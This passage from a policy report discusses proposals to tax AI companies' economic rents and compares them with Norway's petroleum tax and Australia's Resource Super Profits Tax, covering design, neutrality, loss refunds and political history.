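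Supporters of a rent tax reply that some things AI needs will stay scarce. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that frontier companies use computing power, energy, water, data and skilled people on a scale that smaller rivals cannot match, and that a rent tax could recapture the resulting gains. Korinek and Lockwood likewise expect market concentration in AI to generate large rents. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*, though a tax on AI rents would cost Anthropic money.)

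AI developers may not collect the rent that scarcity creates. If they bid against each other for chips, power and engineers, the sellers can raise their prices until the developers earn little more than a normal return. The rent would then go to chipmakers, landowners and highly paid staff, and a tax on frontier AI companies alone would miss it. The supply of some of these inputs can also grow. Korinek and Lockwood note that miners may find more of the rare earths used in computing hardware if they invest in exploration.

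A well-designed rent tax withstands Albrecht's objection, because it collects nothing and deters nobody if competition removes the rent. His argument is still a reason not to count on the revenue, and it is a bigger problem for Sanders's plan to take shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the Treasury's half of the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion, and much of that value could vanish if rivals compete the profits away.

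### The missing owner

In Norway and Australia, the state owns the petroleum or most of the minerals in the ground, so it can charge companies for extracting them. But no government owns the AI models that companies have trained, or most of the text used to train them.

Sanders bases the public's claim on that text. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes Sam Altman saying that AI models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". But if humanity is the owner, Americans, who are about 4 per cent of it, have no special right to the proceeds. Alaska's dividend doesn't have this problem because the state owns the oil and its residents receive the money.

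The law does not make the public the owner either. Faivre and Cen describe *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company over its use of their books. The court held that training a model on the books was fair use, which does not require the authors' permission. Under that ruling, the books belonged to their authors, and Anthropic owed nobody for the training itself.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu asks readers to imagine special taxes designed to slow down railways in the nineteenth century or inventory software in the 1980s. He writes for the Tax Foundation, which favours low rates and few special rules, and he worries that such taxes hold back useful technology. His comparison also weakens the ownership claim. Inventors have always drawn on common knowledge, and railway engineers learned from public science too, but few people would conclude that the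 public therefore owned half of every railway.

One reply is that AI companies copied enormous numbers of works, not just the ideas in them, and sell products that compete with the people who made those works. Faivre and Cen report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and suggest that a tax could pay for a compensation fund for authors. But such a fund would pay authors rather than the public.

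A better reply is that governments can tax what they do not own, as they do with wages. The efficiency argument for taxing rent does not depend on public ownership. The LPE Project article, which argues for a tax payable in new shares, cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to reseed the oyster beds.

Ownership matters more for the rate. A state that sells its own oil can defend a 78 per cent tax as the price of the oil, but it needs another justification for taking 78 per cent of the profit from something a company built. Even if the company trained its models on public text, that doesn't establish what the rate should be.

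Taking shares would make the government an owner of competing companies, which could weaken competition between them. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, notes that Sanders's bill would put government representatives with the same goals on the boards of rival companies. American law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because companies that share directors may stop competing. The bill bars the fund's managers from using their votes to coordinate the companies, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

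### Defining the industry or taxing everyone

A special tax needs a legal definition of AI, which Faivre and Cen show is hard to write. A company that adapts someone else's model may or may not count as a developer. Lawmakers could measure size by computing power, data or revenue, and each measure would cover different companies. Companies could relabel their products, redesign them slightly or split themselves up to fall outside the definition. Taxes on the technology itself have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes an expert who asks what counts as one robot, or one token, when people can endlessly divide and rearrange digital things.

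Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess profits partly because lawmakers would not have to settle what kind of training or model counts as AI. A special tax on AI profits would still require someone to decide which revenue and costs belong to AI, and Google, for example, earns money from AI and advertising, often in the same product. At a 40 per cent rate, a company would save $400 million in tax for every $1 billion of revenue it reclassified as non-AI. Resource taxes also single out one industry, but a mine has a mapped boundary, and an inspector can weigh the ore as it leaves.

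Broader taxes avoid that boundary. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, give the Tax Foundation's view that rules should be simple and apply to every industry. They point out that the early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because these were easy to collect at ports and distilleries, and moved to broader taxes once it could. They also cite a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Few eligible people use it, largely because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Bunn and Muresianu expect a fund for workers displaced by AI to have the same problem.

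Muresianu says that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits, and that Congress could focus it on exceptional profits by letting companies deduct their labour and capital costs in full. Leddy reports that three of his colleagues also prefer taxing AI profits to withdrawing deductions for data centres. Without refunds for losses, though, Muresianu's version of the corporate tax would fall most heavily on risky ventures, as a resource rent tax does.

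Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that existing taxes already capture exceptional returns, so a new one is unnecessary. The US federal government takes 21 per cent of a company's profit, and up to 23.8 per cent of the rest when shareholders receive dividends or sell shares that have risen in value, for a combined rate of up to about 40 per cent. But an AI founder who never sells pays no tax on the gain, and the heirs can sell without paying tax on the rise in value during the founder's lifetime. Michel himself cites an estimate that average effective rates on investment generally fall between the mid-20s and the mid-30s.

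His strongest criticisms concern taxes on computing power. A tax on chips or data centres raises costs for every business that uses AI, and the extra cost builds up as goods pass from one company to the next. That is a good reason to reject several of the bills now before Congress, but it does not apply to a tax on rent.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel of the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center agree that taxing a true windfall does not discourage the investment behind it. But they think such windfalls are hard to capture through a tax and that any real revenue may be years away. They would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general, for example by raising corporate and capital gains rates or ending the capital gains exemption for heirs.

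Gordon and Patel take their evidence from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which models AI's effect on the federal budget. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 per cent of national income to 175 per cent by 2056. AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, depending on the scenario, so debt still reaches about 126 per cent in the best case. The reduction is largest when AI replaces workers and the gains go to the owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at the same rates as wages, debt would fall below its present share of national income. Gordon and Patel fear that a narrow AI tax would lead voters to think Congress had solved a problem it had barely addressed.

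The critics who prefer general reform disagree about what it should be. Muresianu and Michel would protect the normal return on investment from tax, and Muresianu would add a value-added tax. Gordon and Patel would raise taxes on capital income, including the normal return, though Korinek and Lockwood think governments should leave that return untaxed as long as people earn most of their income from work. A rent tax on every company falls between Muresianu and Michel's position and Gordon and Patel's, because it spares the normal return but taxes profits above it more heavily.

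A cash flow tax on all companies would also be hard to apply, because it would have to separate finance from other business. Davidson explains that the simplest version counts sales and purchases but ignores borrowing and interest, so banks, which earn their money by lending, largely escape it. Ross Garnaut and his colleagues had to propose a separate tax for the financial sector. Retailers that offer credit and manufacturers that lease out equipment do both kinds of business, and Davidson expects companies to exploit the distinction. The general tax would replace the dispute over what counts as AI with one over what counts as finance, but tax offices know that dispute well.

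### Facts and fairness

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Over the next few years it should become clear whether rivals compete away the profits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and, if so, whether chipmakers keep the rent. The history of resource taxes shows how far investors trust a government's promise to share their losses. Michel and the Tax Policy Center also disagree about whether income is in fact moving from workers to the owners of capital. Michel puts labour's share of American income close to its long-run average of 69 per cent, while Gordon and Patel expect most of the gains from AI to go to capital.

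Evidence can't settle whether people are entitled to a share in a model trained on their books or blog posts, or whether founders deserve more money than it would have taken to persuade them to start. Even if the rent tax worked perfectly, a libertarian may still think the founders earned the rent. Someone who shares Sanders's view may want the public to own half of an AI company that earns no rent. If a drug company and an AI company earn the same rent, whether the AI company should pay more tax is a question of fairness, unless AI does some harm that medicine does not.

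## Norway's petroleum tax and why it has lasted

Davidson's strongest objection to a cash flow tax was that no government can credibly promise to share investors' losses. Norway is the hardest case for that view to explain. It has taxed oil companies' profits at a combined 78 per cent since 1992, and companies still invest there. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, an official guide, puts the industry's tax payments for 2025 at about NOK 374 billion. The rate has been much steadier than the deductions. Companies and governments have argued for decades over which costs companies can deduct and when, and in 2020 the companies won terms that cost the state tens of billions of kroner.

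### How the special tax began

When Norway awarded its first offshore licences in 1965, nobody knew whether there was any oil, and the government mainly wanted companies to look for it. The Finance Ministry therefore chose to tax oil like any other industry, at 50 per cent of profit, according to Gjerde's *Tax protest from Amoco*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The state also charged a 10 per cent royalty. According to the museum, the companies feared the royalty, which ignored their large costs, more than the tax.

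By 1974 companies had opened the large Ekofisk field, and the oil crisis had quadrupled the price of crude. A government committee concluded that income "which derives from the actual resource as such", and especially the unexpected increase in it, should go to the resource's owner, the state. It proposed a special tax on petroleum alone and a "norm price" for oil, set by a public body, which companies would have to use when calculating their income. Otherwise a company could sell its oil cheaply to a sister company abroad and report little profit in Norway.

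Phillips, Shell, Agip and Norsk Hydro objected that the 1965 licences were binding agreements on tax rates. The government replied that the Storting, Norway's parliament, could not have bound itself to keep a tax rate for ever. Chevron refused to apply for licences in the next round. Amoco abandoned a small field, South-East Tor, after it had bought the steel base for the platform. The Storting passed the tax anyway in June 1975, with only an anti-tax party against it.

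The companies had a reasonable objection, since they had explored on the understanding that Norway would tax them like other firms. But the rise in price was an unforeseen windfall, so a tax on it fell mostly on rent. The tax could still discourage development of marginal fields such as South-East Tor, which Gjerde reports nobody has developed since.

For the next decade the rate followed the oil price.

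| Year | Company tax (%) | Special tax (%) | Total (%) | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 50.8 | 25 | 75.8 | The oil price had quadrupled |
| 1980 | 50.8 | 35 | 85.8 | The price rose again after the Iranian revolution |
| 1986 | 50.8 | 30 | 80.8 | The price fell to $10 a barrel |
| 1992 | 28 | 50 | 78 | General tax reform |
| 2022 | 22 | 71.8, after deducting company tax | 78 | Switch to a cash flow tax |

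Amoco complained in 1984 that the tax made sense only with oil at $40 a barrel, $10 above the price at the time, and it too refused to bid for new licences. The government gave way in 1986, when the price collapsed. It cut the special tax, abolished the royalty for future fields, and let companies start deducting an investment in the year they made it.

### Depreciation, uplift and the argument over interest rates

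Under the 1992 rules, an oil company deducted an investment in six equal yearly parts. Waiting for a deduction costs money, so the special tax also gave an extra deduction, called uplift in English translations. This was a fixed share of the investment's cost, unlike the uplift in a resource rent tax, which is a yearly interest rate on past losses. Norway's uplift was 30 per cent until 2013 and 20.8 per cent by 2020, when companies spread it over four years.

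The Finance Ministry came to think that these deductions were too generous. The Norwegian government's *Omlegging av særskatten for petroleumsvirksomhet til en kontantstrømskatt*, the 2022 bill that replaced them, gives the example of an investment of 100. Over six years the deductions, including one for interest, cut the company's tax by 92. Because the state guaranteed them, the ministry discounted them at a risk-free rate of 1.95 per cent, which made them worth 88 when the company invested. The company therefore bore only 12 of the cost, compared with 23 under a neutral special tax, and kept 22 per cent of the income. On these figures, it would gain from spending another 100 on a platform even if the extra oil were worth only 55.

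Oil companies replied that they did not value deductions that way. Because oil is a risky business, they discounted everything in a project, including deductions, at one high rate. At 10 per cent, the same deductions are worth 75, so the company would see itself as bearing 25 of the cost.

*Taxation and Investment Decisions in Petroleum*, by Davis and Lund, largely sides with the ministry. Standard finance theory holds that a safe payment is worth the same whoever receives it, and Norway had done a great deal to make the deductions safe. From 2002 companies could carry losses forward with interest. From 2005 the state refunded the tax value of exploration costs to companies that had no profit to deduct them from, and it paid out unused losses when a company closed down. By Lund's calculation, the rules after 2013 encouraged too much investment by any company that discounted its deductions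 at less than 5.9 per cent, and risk-free rates were lower than that. But the surveys cited in the paper give only modest evidence that companies follow the theory. In a 2003 survey, at most 10 per cent of European companies said they used a separate rate for such deductions.

*Investment neutrality in resource rent taxation* (Ahi, Blomgren and colleagues, 2025) used companies' responses to a cash flow tax to test whether the old rules overpaid or underpaid them for investing. Overpaid companies should have opposed the tax, and underpaid ones should have welcomed it. The responses suggested underpayment. The test is indirect, because a company short of cash might welcome getting money sooner even if the old rules overpaid it.

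Whoever was right about investment, the arrangement was a bad deal for the state, which was giving the companies something it valued at 88 and they valued at 75. If the state paid its share at once, it could give up less and the companies could still feel better off.

### The relief of 2020

The industry used this argument when the pandemic cut the oil price. In *Solutions when jobs are on the line*, the law firm BAHR describes drafting a proposal with the oil company Aker BP over "a few hectic days". The proposal would let companies deduct the whole of an investment immediately from both taxes. The main trade union and employers' confederations backed the plan, which supporters presented as a way to save jobs at the yards and suppliers that build platforms.

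The government responded in May with *Temporary amendments to the Petroleum Taxation Act* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2020). Companies would get the immediate deduction in the special tax only, with an uplift of 10 per cent. The ministry estimated that this would leave companies with about NOK 100 billion more during 2020 and 2021. Because the uplift was smaller than before, the bill would also raise tax revenue by NOK 14 billion over time, discounted at a risk-free rate. For companies that required a return of 8 per cent after inflation, the bill was a tax cut of about NOK 15 billion.

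The companies said the government's proposed tax relief was not enough. Prime Minister Erna Solberg, who led a minority government, urged lawmakers to show some "spine", according to Bloomberg's *Oil Crisis Shows Richest Nordic Country Remains a Crude Addict* (2020). She warned that better terms could fund investments with too low a return, but gave in to the opposition parties and the lobbying, Adomaitis reported for Reuters in *Norway Parliament Grants More Tax Relief to Oil Companies*. On 8 June her three governing parties agreed with Labour, the Centre Party and the Progress Party to raise the uplift to 24 per cent. This turned an expected gain of NOK 14 billion into an expected loss of NOK 8 billion. Equinor, the largest producer, and Aker BP confirmed several projects within a day.

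The companies had wanted the immediate deduction to apply to company tax as well, rather than the uplift. BAHR says the ministry expected that change to raise NOK 7 billion. Solberg's government refused because it wanted company tax to work the same way in every industry, and parliament compensated the companies with the uplift. Skårdalsmo and Falnes report in *Veidnes, friinntekt og PUD i 2022* that Siv Jensen, the Progress Party leader, complained that the deal cost NOK 8 billion more than necessary. BAHR has an obvious interest in its account, but a ministry estimate given to the Storting makes it credible. For investments in 2020 and 2021, the industry association's plan would have cut revenue by NOK 122.5 billion up to 2022 and raised it by NOK 126 billion from 2023 to 2027, so before interest it would only have postponed tax.

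The final cost was larger than parliament expected. *From fossil subsidies to international climate finance* (2024), a Vista Analyse report commissioned by Norwegian Church Aid, which wanted the money for climate aid, puts the lost revenue at NOK 68 billion on investments of NOK 654 billion. By 2023 the uplift had fallen to 12.4 per cent, which saved a company 8.9 in special tax for every 100 it invested. The company therefore bore about 13 of every 100 invested but kept 22 per cent of the income, so a project that lost 40 per cent of its investment before tax could still break even for its owner.

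The NOK 68 billion and NOK 8 billion estimates use different baselines. Parliament's estimate is relative to the old rules, under which companies already bore only 12 per cent of the cost by the ministry's method. Vista Analyse's is relative to a neutral tax. About half of Vista Analyse's figure relates to investments in 2020 and 2021, when the old rules were the alternative and companies would have received much of that money anyway. The other half is a better measure of what companies gained from lobbying, because from 2022 projects outside the relief got no uplift.

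Sixty per cent of Norwegians supported the aid in a survey by Opinion for the state broadcaster, according to newsinenglish.no's *Majority supports aid to oil industry*. So the tax that companies had failed to stop in 1975 was vulnerable to a well-organised campaign in 2020, when jobs were at stake and the industry asked for better deductions instead of a lower rate.

### How the tax works now

In August 2021 the Solberg government proposed making the immediate deduction permanent and abolishing the uplift for new projects. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021) gave two main reasons: the change would make the special tax neutral, and it would remove the need to argue about the value of future deductions by eliminating them. The Labour-led government that took over that autumn carried the plan through.

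An oil company now pays 22 per cent company tax, deducts that tax from its income, and pays a special tax of 71.8 per cent on what remains. Out of an extra 100 of profit, 22 goes in company tax and 71.8 per cent of the other 78 goes in special tax:

22 + 0.78 × 71.8 = 78.

Suppose a company with no other income spends 100 on a platform, and the field then brings in 150 after running costs over the next five years. The company deducts the whole 100 from its income for the special tax at once. This gives it a loss of 100, and the state pays it 71.8 the following year. The company then has 28.2 of its own money in the field.

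The company deducts the 100 over six years for company tax, as before. It makes a profit of 50 over the life of the field and pays 11 in company tax. The special tax is charged on 150 − 11 = 139 and comes to 99.8. The company is left with 39.2, which is 11 more than the 28.2 it put in. The state has collected 110.8 and paid out 71.8, a net gain of 39, or 78 per cent of the profit.

The special tax is almost exactly a Brown tax. The company tax is not neutral, because it also falls on the normal return. The government intends this, so that oil companies pay the same tax on ordinary profit as other companies.

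The refund no longer covers the full 78 per cent of a loss, as the earlier exploration refund did. If the company spends 100 on a dry well, it gets 71.8 back and carries the loss forward for company tax, without interest. When it eventually earns a profit, the loss reduces its company tax by 22. But lower company tax means a smaller deduction from the special tax, which rises by 15.8, so the net saving is only 6.2. A company that never earns a profit bears 28.2 per cent of the cost of the well, although it would have kept only 22 per cent of the profit from a successful one.

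Even so, the state does pay the refunds. Petro.no's *Oljeskatt* (2021) reports that 37 companies received NOK 40.2 billion for 2020, when the relief allowed companies to claim refunds for all their losses. Only 11 companies paid tax for that year, a total of NOK 18.8 billion, whereas petroleum tax had brought in NOK 111.4 billion the year before. The 2022 bill also lets companies pledge a refund as security for a loan, and that security would be worthless if banks doubted the state would pay.

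Most of the 31 replies to the government's consultation were broadly positive. The industry association, Norsk olje og gass, was among the supporters but still wanted the immediate deduction to cover company tax as well. Environmental groups thought the reform too weak. In the Storting finance committee's report on the bill, *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om omlegging av særskatten for petroleumsvirksomhet til en kontantstrømskatt*, every party except Progress agreed to confine the change to the special tax.

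Switching from one tax to another can distort decisions. Lund, in *Neutrality of a resource super profits tax*, found this flaw in Australia's RSPT, which promised refunds for new costs but not for those companies had already incurred. Companies would have had a reason to favour choices that made them more likely to use their old deductions. Norway's parliament avoided this problem by having the state pay out the tax value of unused losses dating back as far as 2002.

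Norway's transition was not neutral either. Only projects whose owners submitted a development plan before the end of 2022 kept the uplift for years afterwards. Companies rushed to apply, and Vista Analyse counts 19 approvals in 2023, more than in any earlier year. The Labour-led government had promised to leave the relief as parliament intended it, but the 2023 budget cut the uplift on future spending by almost a third.

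### What the state owns

The 78 per cent tax is only part of the state's share. Since 1965, Norway has decided who may drill and where, under a licensing system adapted from its hydropower rules. In 1972 it founded an oil company, Statoil, and from 1973 gave it stakes in some of the most promising areas. The state owns 67 per cent of the company, which is now called Equinor.

At first the state shared in successes but not in failures. Private companies paid for all the exploration, and Statoil could buy into a licence once they had found oil. Kvadsheim, in *New tax regime*, gives the example of a company with an even chance of finding a field worth NOK 50 million after an exploration cost of NOK 20 million. Without Statoil, it gains NOK 5 million on average. If Statoil can take half of any success for half the exploration cost, the company gains NOK 15 million or loses NOK 20 million, an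 average loss of NOK 2.5 million, so it will not drill. The government dropped the arrangement for foreign companies from 1987, when it needed them to explore.

The state also owns shares in many fields directly through the State's Direct Financial Interest, which the state company Petoro manages. These holdings have the same economic effect as a Brown tax, but they make the state a co-owner.

All the state's petroleum income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which the Storting established in 1990 and which invests abroad. Since 2001 a fiscal rule has limited what governments may spend from the fund each year to its expected real return, originally about 4 per cent. The fund was worth about NOK 17,000 billion in April 2024. The fund also makes refunds easier to afford. The government expected the 2022 reform to reduce that year's tax revenue by NOK 45 billion, but the fund absorbed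 the loss and the annual budget was unaffected.

### Why the tax has survived

The best-documented reason the tax has lasted is that the state has mostly kept its promises to companies that had already invested. Davis and Lund found only one major unexpected change that hurt companies between 1992 and 2018, the 2013 cut in the uplift, and it did not apply to licence holders who had already filed a development plan. When the oil company Talisman left Norway in 2015, the state refunded NOK 3.4 billion of its unused deductions despite public attention to the size of such payments. Norway offers no contracts that guarantee tax rates, so investors have only this record to rely on, and they seem to value it. Aker BP's finance chief called fiscal stability "the key strength" of the Norwegian shelf, according to PE Media Network's *Norway seeks return to fiscal stability*.

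The tax's broad political support is equally well documented. The seven parties that had governed since 1992 won 92.5 per cent of the vote in 2017, so no likely change of government threatened the tax. It is harder to say whether this support preserved the tax or the tax's revenue created the support, but probably both happened.

Oil fields cannot move, which surely weakened the protests of the 1970s. Chevron could refuse a licence but could not take the oil elsewhere, and the state had its own company that could drill. This is an inference from the outcome, though a strong one.

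A more speculative explanation is that the tax survived because governments relaxed it in bad times. Kvadsheim sees a pattern in 1986 and 2020, when the state took on more risk because companies were afraid to invest. Both concessions followed a collapse in the oil price, but nobody can show that the tax would have failed without them. The principle that the oil belongs to the Norwegian people, which a government report set out in the 1970s, may also have helped. It gave politicians a simple justification for a high rate, but no one has measured how much that mattered.

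Scholars often attribute Norway's success with oil to its honest institutions and high levels of trust. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen, 2025) quotes one study's conclusion that the only way to copy Norway is "to start with 4.5 million Norwegians", but also shows that two Iraqi experts, the geologist Farouk Al-Kasim and the lawyer Hasan Zakariya, helped shape Norwegian policy in the early 1970s. A state oil company alone cannot explain Norway's success. Norway founded its company when state oil companies were becoming normal among the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and many exporting countries ended up with corruption and stagnation.

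State ownership did not stop the industry from lobbying over the tax either. In 2020 Equinor, which is two-thirds owned by the state, was among the companies arguing that the government's offer of tax relief was too small.

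## The design of Australia's Resource Super Profits Tax

Norway pays oil companies most of the tax value of a loss the year after they make it. Australia's RSPT would also have made the state a partner in every project, but the state would have paid its share of a failed mine's costs only when the mine closed. It would have taken its share of profits even from mines that companies had already built, and most of the argument over the tax's design was about those two choices.

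### From the Henry review to the RSPT

In 2008 the Labor government asked a panel led by Ken Henry, the head of the Treasury, to review Australia's tax system. The panel delivered its report, *Australia's future tax system* (Australian Treasury), in December 2009, and the government published it the following May. The panel saw a resource tax as the price companies pay for a public asset, because most Australian minerals belong to the public until a company extracts them. The states mainly charged royalties, which forced marginal mines to close early and raised too little when prices were high. The Treasurer, Wayne Swan, told parliament that governments had collected a third of mining profits before the last boom and only a seventh by the end of it, according to the Australian Treasury's *A Stronger Economy and a Fairer Share for All Australians* (2010).

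The panel recommended replacing the royalties with a single federal tax of 40 per cent on the rent from each oil, gas or mineral project, excluding low-value materials such as clay and salt. It also suggested auctioning exploration permits, so that the public would collect in advance some of the rent that companies expected to keep.

On 2 May 2010 Kevin Rudd's government announced the RSPT, which was to start on 1 July 2012. It kept the 40 per cent rate but let the states go on charging royalties, a change Frontier Economics attributes to the risk of a constitutional challenge. The federal government would refund the royalties to the companies, in cash if a royalty exceeded the RSPT due. Hogan, in *Non-renewable resource taxation*, notes that the refund covered only royalties the states had already introduced or announced. Otherwise a state could have raised its royalty and left the federal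 government to pay for it.

Revenue from the tax would pay for a cut in company tax from 30 to 28 per cent and for tax breaks on retirement savings. The Australian Government's *A fair share of our resources* (2010) also lists A$5.6 billion over a decade for infrastructure and an exploration rebate worth A$1.1 billion. The announcement on the Australian Treasury's website warned that the whole package depended on the new tax.

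Companies would deduct the RSPT before working out their company tax. Out of 100 of rent, a company would pay 40 in RSPT and 28 per cent of the remaining 60:

40 + 0.28 × 60 = 56.8.

The panel had aimed for a total of 55 per cent, with company tax at 25 per cent, and gave a formula for keeping it there:

r = (0.55 − c)/(1 − c),

where r is the rent tax rate and c the company tax rate. With company tax at 28 per cent, the formula gives a rent tax of 37.5 per cent, not 40, although the panel allowed for some flexibility while company tax was coming down.

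In International Mining's *2010-2011 budget casts further doubt over Australian resource tax* (2010), Brendan Pearson of the Minerals Council of Australia warned that a 57 per cent rate would "put a hand brake on industry growth". Swan called 56.8 per cent a theoretical maximum, because the RSPT would exempt part of every project's profit. The table shows the tax on an investment of 100 that pays off after one year, assuming a government bond rate of 6 per cent.

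| Profit | RSPT | Company tax | Total tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.7 | 28% |
| 15 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 50 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 53% |

Swan gave the same 45 per cent figure for a project earning a 15 per cent return. Both figures were correct, but the miners' was the tax rate on the last dollar of profit from a rich mine, while Swan's was the rate on the whole profit of a moderately good one.

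### A promise instead of a payment

Under a pure Brown tax at 40 per cent, the state would give a company 40 in cash for every 100 it spent. Under the RSPT, the company would fund the whole 100 and carry the cost forward as a deduction, adding interest each year at the long-term government bond rate. The state would pay the company 40 per cent of any deduction still unused when the mine closed.

Suppose a company spends 100 on a mine that fails a year later, and the bond rate is 6 per cent. With interest, the loss has grown to 106, and the state refunds 40 per cent of it, or 42.4. If the company thinks the promise is as safe as a government bond, it discounts the refund at 6 per cent and values it at 40 today, which is what the Brown tax would have paid. If it discounts the refund at 12 per cent, the return it requires from a mine, the refund is worth only 37.9.

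The same gap of 2.1 appears if the mine succeeds. Suppose it returns 112, exactly the 12 per cent the company requires. The RSPT takes 40 per cent of 112 − 106, or 2.4, and leaves 109.6. An economist would divide this into 67.2, a 12 per cent return on the 60 the company has in effect invested in the mine, and 42.4, a 6 per cent return on the 40 it has in effect lent the state. Each part earns what its risk requires, so the tax is neutral. But a company that wants 12 per cent on the whole 100 discounts the 109.6 to 97.9 and does not build the mine.

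Delay makes the disagreement much bigger. If the mine took ten years to fail, the refund would be 71.6. That is still worth 40 today if discounted at the bond rate, but only 23.1 if discounted at 12 per cent.

Mining executives complained that the tax treated every return above 6 per cent as a super profit. Swan called this a deliberate misrepresentation and replied that a project earning 6 per cent would pay less than before, because of the royalty refund and the company tax cut. The 6 per cent was the interest rate on the state's debt to the company and, as Swan rightly said, not an estimate of what a mine needs to earn. But the mistake was easy to make when a tax on "super profits" started at the bond rate, and even Club Troppo's sympathetic blog post *The long and the short of the new Resource Rent 'Tax'* (2010) suggested that the name had helped the alarmists.

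The review panel postponed the state's contribution for practical reasons. Revenue would arrive sooner and vary less, and officials could budget for the costs and audit them more easily. Frontier Economics suspected that the government's plan to return the budget to surplus by 2012–13 was another reason. It asked why, if the promise to contribute later was as good as a bond, the government didn't sell ordinary bonds and pay the miners in cash. This question does not prove bad faith, since a government worried about its published accounts might have preferred the promise even if it fully intended to pay, but it does show that the state valued not having to find the money at the start.

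Frontier Economics worried, as Davidson later did, that in a recession a government might break its promise to pay the refund, and pointed out that a bond, unlike the refund, is a contract. The interest rate would change every year, and the company could not know when the state would repay. The company would probably also struggle to sell its claim to the refund or borrow against it. A critic quoted by Crikey said "No bank wants to fund a failed project" in the hope of recovering 40 per cent through the tax system. Norway could point to years of refunds when it asked banks to trust its promise, but Australia's existing petroleum tax had never refunded a failed project's losses.

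Economists were less united than the government suggested. Frontier Economics points out that George Fane and Ben Smith, who had worked out the theory behind the guarantee, both objected to the proposal in the national press. Yet Smith had signed an open letter by 20 economists in support of the tax, and Swan quoted him calling the industry's predictions "entirely false". Smith objected to the deferral and wanted the government to pay its share of the costs up front. Of all the criticisms of the RSPT, this one is most clearly about a detail. Cash payments would have resolved it, but the government would have had to pay 40 per cent of the cost of every new mine years before most of them paid any tax.

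### Mines that already existed

The review panel wanted the tax to cover existing mines, because much of the industry's growth would come from expanding them and running two systems side by side would be expensive. Revenue was another reason. Ergas, Harrison and Pincus (2010), in *Some economics of mining taxation*, estimate that new projects might have produced no net revenue for a decade.

Owners of existing mines would get a starting base, an amount they could deduct for past investment. The government proposed to set this base at the value in the companies' books, which leaves out the value of the ore. Owners could deduct it over five years, in shares of 36, 24, 15, 15 and 10 per cent, according to Mondaq.

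A successful mine's book value could be far below its market value. If a mine had a book value of 100 and a market value of 300, then, ignoring the royalty refund, the state would acquire 40 per cent of its future income, worth 120, and give the owners deductions worth 40. The owners would lose 80. If the starting base were the market value, the deductions would be worth 120, and neither the owners nor the state would gain or lose. Frontier Economics concluded that everything the government gained from existing mines would come from paying less than the mines were worth. The loss would fall on current shareholders, including anyone who had bought shares just before the announcement and so missed the boom.

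Ergas and his colleagues say that much of this income was quasi-rent. The companies had also paid for unsuccessful exploration and failed ventures, and had long since written off those costs. The state had shared none of these losses but would now tax the successful ventures at 40 per cent. Companies with heavy debts would suffer most, because the RSPT allowed no deduction for interest. Ergas and his colleagues cite a Treasury minute on the iron ore miner Fortescue, which had borrowed heavily to build its mines. The minute estimated that the tax would take more than all of Fortescue's cash flow in 2013–14 and 90 per cent the following year.

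The panel answered that companies had never owned the ore in the ground, and that investors should have allowed for higher royalties because state governments had raised them before without compensating anyone. In 2008, for example, Queensland introduced a 10 per cent royalty on the part of the coal price above $100 a tonne, compared with 7 per cent below it. This was a precedent, but a much smaller change than a 40 per cent tax on profits. The panel accepted that applying the tax to existing mines might make investors more nervous for some years.

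The open letter from the 20 economists argued that high profits made it a good time for mining companies to adjust. Ergas and his colleagues, who opposed the tax, thought this argument weak and tried to build a better case for the tax. They reasoned that owners would keep running mines they had already paid for, so taxing those mines would do little immediate damage. They added that it might be fair to renegotiate the mining rights, because nobody could have foreseen when the states granted them how much ore and coal China would buy.

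They rejected both arguments. They said that a government that has taken part of the value of existing mines has more reason to do so again, and that investors will demand higher returns on new mines. They also denied that the wealth was a surprise, citing a 1962 Treasury survey that expected the discoveries in Western Australia to raise growth "quite incalculably". The survey is weak evidence, since someone could expect large exports in 1962 without expecting the prices of 2008. Their first point is stronger, but nobody could measure in advance how much investment the loss of trust would deter.

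The dispute over existing mines was about the transition to the tax, since a government could tax the rent of new mines and exempt the old ones. Unlike the dispute over the deferred refund, it could not be resolved cheaply, because every increase in the starting base would have reduced the revenue that the rest of the package needed.

### Can a tax office see the costs?

Ergas and his colleagues also objected in principle to taxing rent through a company's accounts. Such a tax is neutral only if the state shares every cost, and no tax office can recognise them all. A manager's extra effort, or the bonus that rewards it, may not count as a cost of any particular mine. At a 40 per cent rate, a dollar of deductible spending costs the company 60 cents, so it would gain by spending up to $1.67 on deductible items to save $1 on items it cannot deduct. At a 90 per cent rate, it would spend up to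 $10.

Iron ore poses a further problem because the large producers in Western Australia's Pilbara region run their mines, railways and ports as a single operation. The RSPT would fall on profit at the mine gate, where nobody sells the ore, so officials would have to estimate a price. Setting it too high would tax the railway's profits as if they were rent, while setting it too low would leave some rent untaxed. Ergas and colleagues report that the Treasury admitted in a minute about Fortescue that this was a "difficult area of the RSPT".

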